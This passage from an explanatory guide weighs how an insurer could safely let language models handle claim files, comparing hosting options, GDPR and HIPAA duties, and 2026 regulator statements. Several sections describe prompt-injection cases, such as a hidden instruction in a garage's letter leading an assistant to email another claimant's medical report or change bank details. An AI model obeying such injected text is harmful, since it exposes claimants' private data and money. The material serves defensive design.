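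The first condition limits M however unlikely the loss is. This matters most when nobody can estimate the probability well. One model's attack success rate ranged from 0.07% to almost 57% in Anthropic's tests, so the insurer shouldn't accept a ruinous loss because of one low figure. If it had good evidence that the loss would happen less than once in 10,000 years, it could reasonably relax the limit. Applied strictly, the limit would also forbid the insurer's existing file store, which keeps all 200,000 files on a computer that a hacker might break into. But the insurer has to store its claims to do business, and it doesn't have to let a model read them all at once.

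### Three tasks at the insurer

Suppose handlers ask for three new features. The first would summarise one claim, using a model with no tools. The second would answer any question using all 200,000 files, and the third would pay claims without human supervision.

| | Summarise one claim | Answer from all files | Pay claims unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst single loss | A misleading summary | Disclosure of every file | Payments to fraudsters until somebody notices |
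| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, by checking the file before acting | No | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly |
| Who bears it? | The insurer or one claimant | Claimants | The insurer if it pays wrongly, claimants if it refuses wrongly |
| Benefit | 100 hours a day, if each handler saves five minutes on 12 claims | Finding fraud that no single handler would see | Faster payments and less routine work |
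| Alternative | Reading the file | Database queries | Fixed rules |

The insurer should build the first feature. Ordinary software can load the claim Priya has open and show her the summary as plain text, so the model never chooses a file or a recipient. If she only needs to know about the car, the software can leave out the medical reports. A hidden sentence in a garage's letter could still make the summary falsely state that an engineer has inspected the damage, so Priya should check the original documents before she approves a payment that depends on that inspection.

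The second feature fails the first condition, so the insurer should not give any single session all the files, but it can still get much of the benefit. For example, if a fraud analyst wants to know which clinics appear most often in whiplash claims, the model can write a database query after seeing only the column names. An ordinary program can then run the query with the analyst's permissions and show the result to the analyst, so the model never sees a claimant's record.

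Some patterns are hidden in free text, such as accident statements, which a query can't search well. To find these, the insurer could use the map-reduce pattern and have the model read each file in a separate session, picking the clinic and the type of injury from fixed lists. A malicious statement could then falsify only that file's entry. The model would still have read all 200,000 files, so the insurer would have to consider what the model's supplier does with the text.

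Fixed rules can handle most of the third feature. Ordinary software could pay for a windscreen automatically if the policy is active, the garage is approved and the bill is under £500. If garages send their bills as letters, a model could extract the amount. The payment system would pay only verified accounts and no more than £10,000 a day in total, so the insurer could lose at most £30,000 over a three-day weekend, which it can afford.

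The software should pass every possible refusal to a handler, because a claimant would be harmed by a wrong one. Fixed rules also make mistakes easier to trace. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical group of agents that make an error while approving payments together. Investigators struggle to work out which agent or design choice was responsible, because each agent made part of the decision and the logs are fragmented. An insurer that uses fixed rules can look up the one that released the money.

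### Private hosting, disconnected networks and confidential computing

Organisations with very sensitive data often change where the model runs. This can keep the data from the supplier and other outsiders, but who is kept out depends on the location chosen.

With private hosting, an organisation runs the model on computers it controls, so the text never reaches a supplier that might store it, misuse it or lose it in a breach. Storage is a practical concern with the most capable models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring 30 days' retention of all business customers' traffic on models of that class, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic uses the data to detect attacks and jailbreaks but not to train models, logs all human access, and deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases. If the insurer processed its 200,000 accident statements with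 such a model within a month, Anthropic would briefly hold a copy of them all.

Anthropic plans to offer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would store prompts and responses in the customer's own infrastructure and run automated safety checks there. Until then, some vetted cybersecurity customers who already have an agreement that Anthropic stores nothing can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. To host a model fully privately, the insurer would need one whose weights it can obtain, and would have to secure the servers and watch for attacks itself.

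A disconnected network has no link to the internet or to any other network that leads there, so attackers can't reach it remotely and software inside can't send data out directly. People still have to bring documents in and take results out, and both can carry something harmful. A disconnected network would suit studying old accident statements but not running an assistant that answers email.

Confidential computing protects data from whoever runs the computer. Ordinary encryption covers data on a disk or in transit, but a program normally has to decrypt data in memory to use it, and an administrator of a rented server may be able to read that memory. Some processors can encrypt a region of memory so that other software on the machine, including the hypervisor, can't read it. The customer also needs to know which program is running there, so the processor computes a fingerprint of the program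 and signs it with a key built into the chip. The customer's key server releases the decryption key only if the fingerprint matches that of the approved software. This check is called remote attestation. The method depends on the chip being secure, and researchers have extracted secrets from several such designs.

| Measure | Whom it keeps out | Who can still do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Private hosting | The model's supplier and anyone who breaks into the supplier | Anyone who can get text into the model's context window |
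| Disconnected network | Remote attackers | Insiders, and authors of documents that staff bring in |
| Confidential computing | The server's operator and other software on the machine | Anyone who can influence the approved program through its input |

### Misuse by an authorised session

None of these measures prevents the misuse of data that a session is allowed to use. Suppose Priya asks the assistant to reply to a garage's letter that contains a hidden instruction to attach Mr Lindqvist's medical report. Priya handles both the Okafor and Lindqvist claims, and the insurer hasn't yet limited the assistant to one case at a time, so the session has access to the report.

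If the insurer hosts the model privately, the supplier never sees the report, but the garage still receives it. The model reads the instruction and requests the report from the file store, which releases it because Priya has permission to open it. The mail server then sends it to the garage.

Confidential computing doesn't change this outcome. Remote attestation correctly confirms that the approved program is running, because the attacker changed only the text that the program reads. The processor decrypts the report inside protected memory so that the model can work on it, and the program then follows the attacker's instructions and puts the report in an email, so the attacker doesn't need to read that memory.

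The email can't leave a disconnected network. But if a member of staff scans the garage's letter into the system, its hidden instruction can still lead the assistant to change Mr Lindqvist's bank details, or to copy part of his report into a letter that Priya prints and posts.

The insurer earlier estimated expected exposure by multiplying the number of attempts, the attack success rate and the number of files within reach. Private hosting and confidential computing change none of these. A disconnected network may reduce the number of attempts, since strangers can't email it, but the number of files within reach stays the same. The insurer therefore still needs narrow permissions and checks on each tool call wherever the model runs. Confidential computing can help protect those checks from tampering if they also run inside the protected memory.

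### Data minimisation and security

The law also limits what the insurer may give a model. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data in the European Union, and Britain has its own version. *Data protection and privacy risks*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains how these rules apply to agents. Personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, a principle called data minimisation. An organisation must therefore define the purpose first, and the ICO warns against defining it so broadly that it covers anything an agent might do.

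The ICO says an agent should not have access to information "just because it might be useful in the future", although some organisations told it that agents work better with a lot of context from the start. It compares data minimisation to the principle of least privilege. The insurer's engineers would have trouble defending the shared account as necessary. Private hosting wouldn't help them, because data minimisation covers an organisation's own use of data as well as what it sends to others.

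The GDPR also requires appropriate technical and organisational measures to keep data secure. The AEPD explains that the appropriate measures depend on the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the processing and the risk to people. The law doesn't require a model that nobody can fool, and it doesn't set a maximum acceptable attack success rate. Medical reports are in a special category of data with extra protection, so the insurer needs a further legal ground to process them. An agent can also infer a health condition from ordinary documents, and the ICO expects organisations to assess that possibility.

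The insurer must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting any deployment that is likely to put people at high risk. The AEPD says an organisation should review an existing assessment when it adds an agent to the process, though it doesn't think every use of an agent requires an assessment.

Paying claims without human review raises a separate legal problem. Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, with tighter limits when the decision uses health data. Britain has revised its rules on automated decisions, but people still have the right to be told about significant ones, to contest them and to ask for a person to intervene. Refusing an injury claim is clearly a significant decision. Replacing the language model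 with fixed rules doesn't remove these duties, because the law covers both.

The United States has a similar principle for health data. The Privacy Rule of HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, requires health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that process records for them to make reasonable efforts to use and disclose only the "minimum necessary" health information for the purpose. They have to work out which staff need which kinds of information, and they may not use a patient's entire record unless they can justify needing it all. The limit doesn't apply when they disclose information to a healthcare provider for treatment, or to the patient. A health insurer that wanted a model to check one hospital bill would therefore have to justify giving it the patient's whole history. HIPAA doesn't generally cover car insurers, even when they hold medical reports.

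### What regulators said about agents in 2026

European regulators have begun to apply these general duties to agents. In February, the AEPD presented Meta's Rule of Two as a minimum that organisations must meet. It considers the rule a starting point, because an agent can satisfy it and still use inaccurate data or more data than it needs. In October, the agency advised users not to give agents permanent authorisations and to review the agents' memory and history, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026).

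Britain has no final rules specifically for agents yet. In a January 2026 report, the ICO gave connecting an agent to databases it doesn't need as an example of poor design, though Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the report was explicitly not formal guidance. In May, the ICO (2026) announced plans for dedicated guidance on agents and a code of practice on AI. In October, the ICO's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as quoted in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026).

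The regulator then asked companies for evidence by 20 November. The answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The questions cover how companies isolate sessions, identify agents and keep logs that reveal tampering (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). The insurer would be wise to have answers to them before it connects its files.

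On 4 December, Ireland's data protection regulator warned that when somebody connects an agent to their messages, the people who write to them probably don't know that the agent can read what they send. The warning appears in the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), which mainly concerns training. Several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages that agents could reach, and the regulator obtained commitments that they won't. The insurer's claimants probably don't know that a model may read their emails either, so the insurer should tell them and offer a way to send a psychiatric report straight to a handler.
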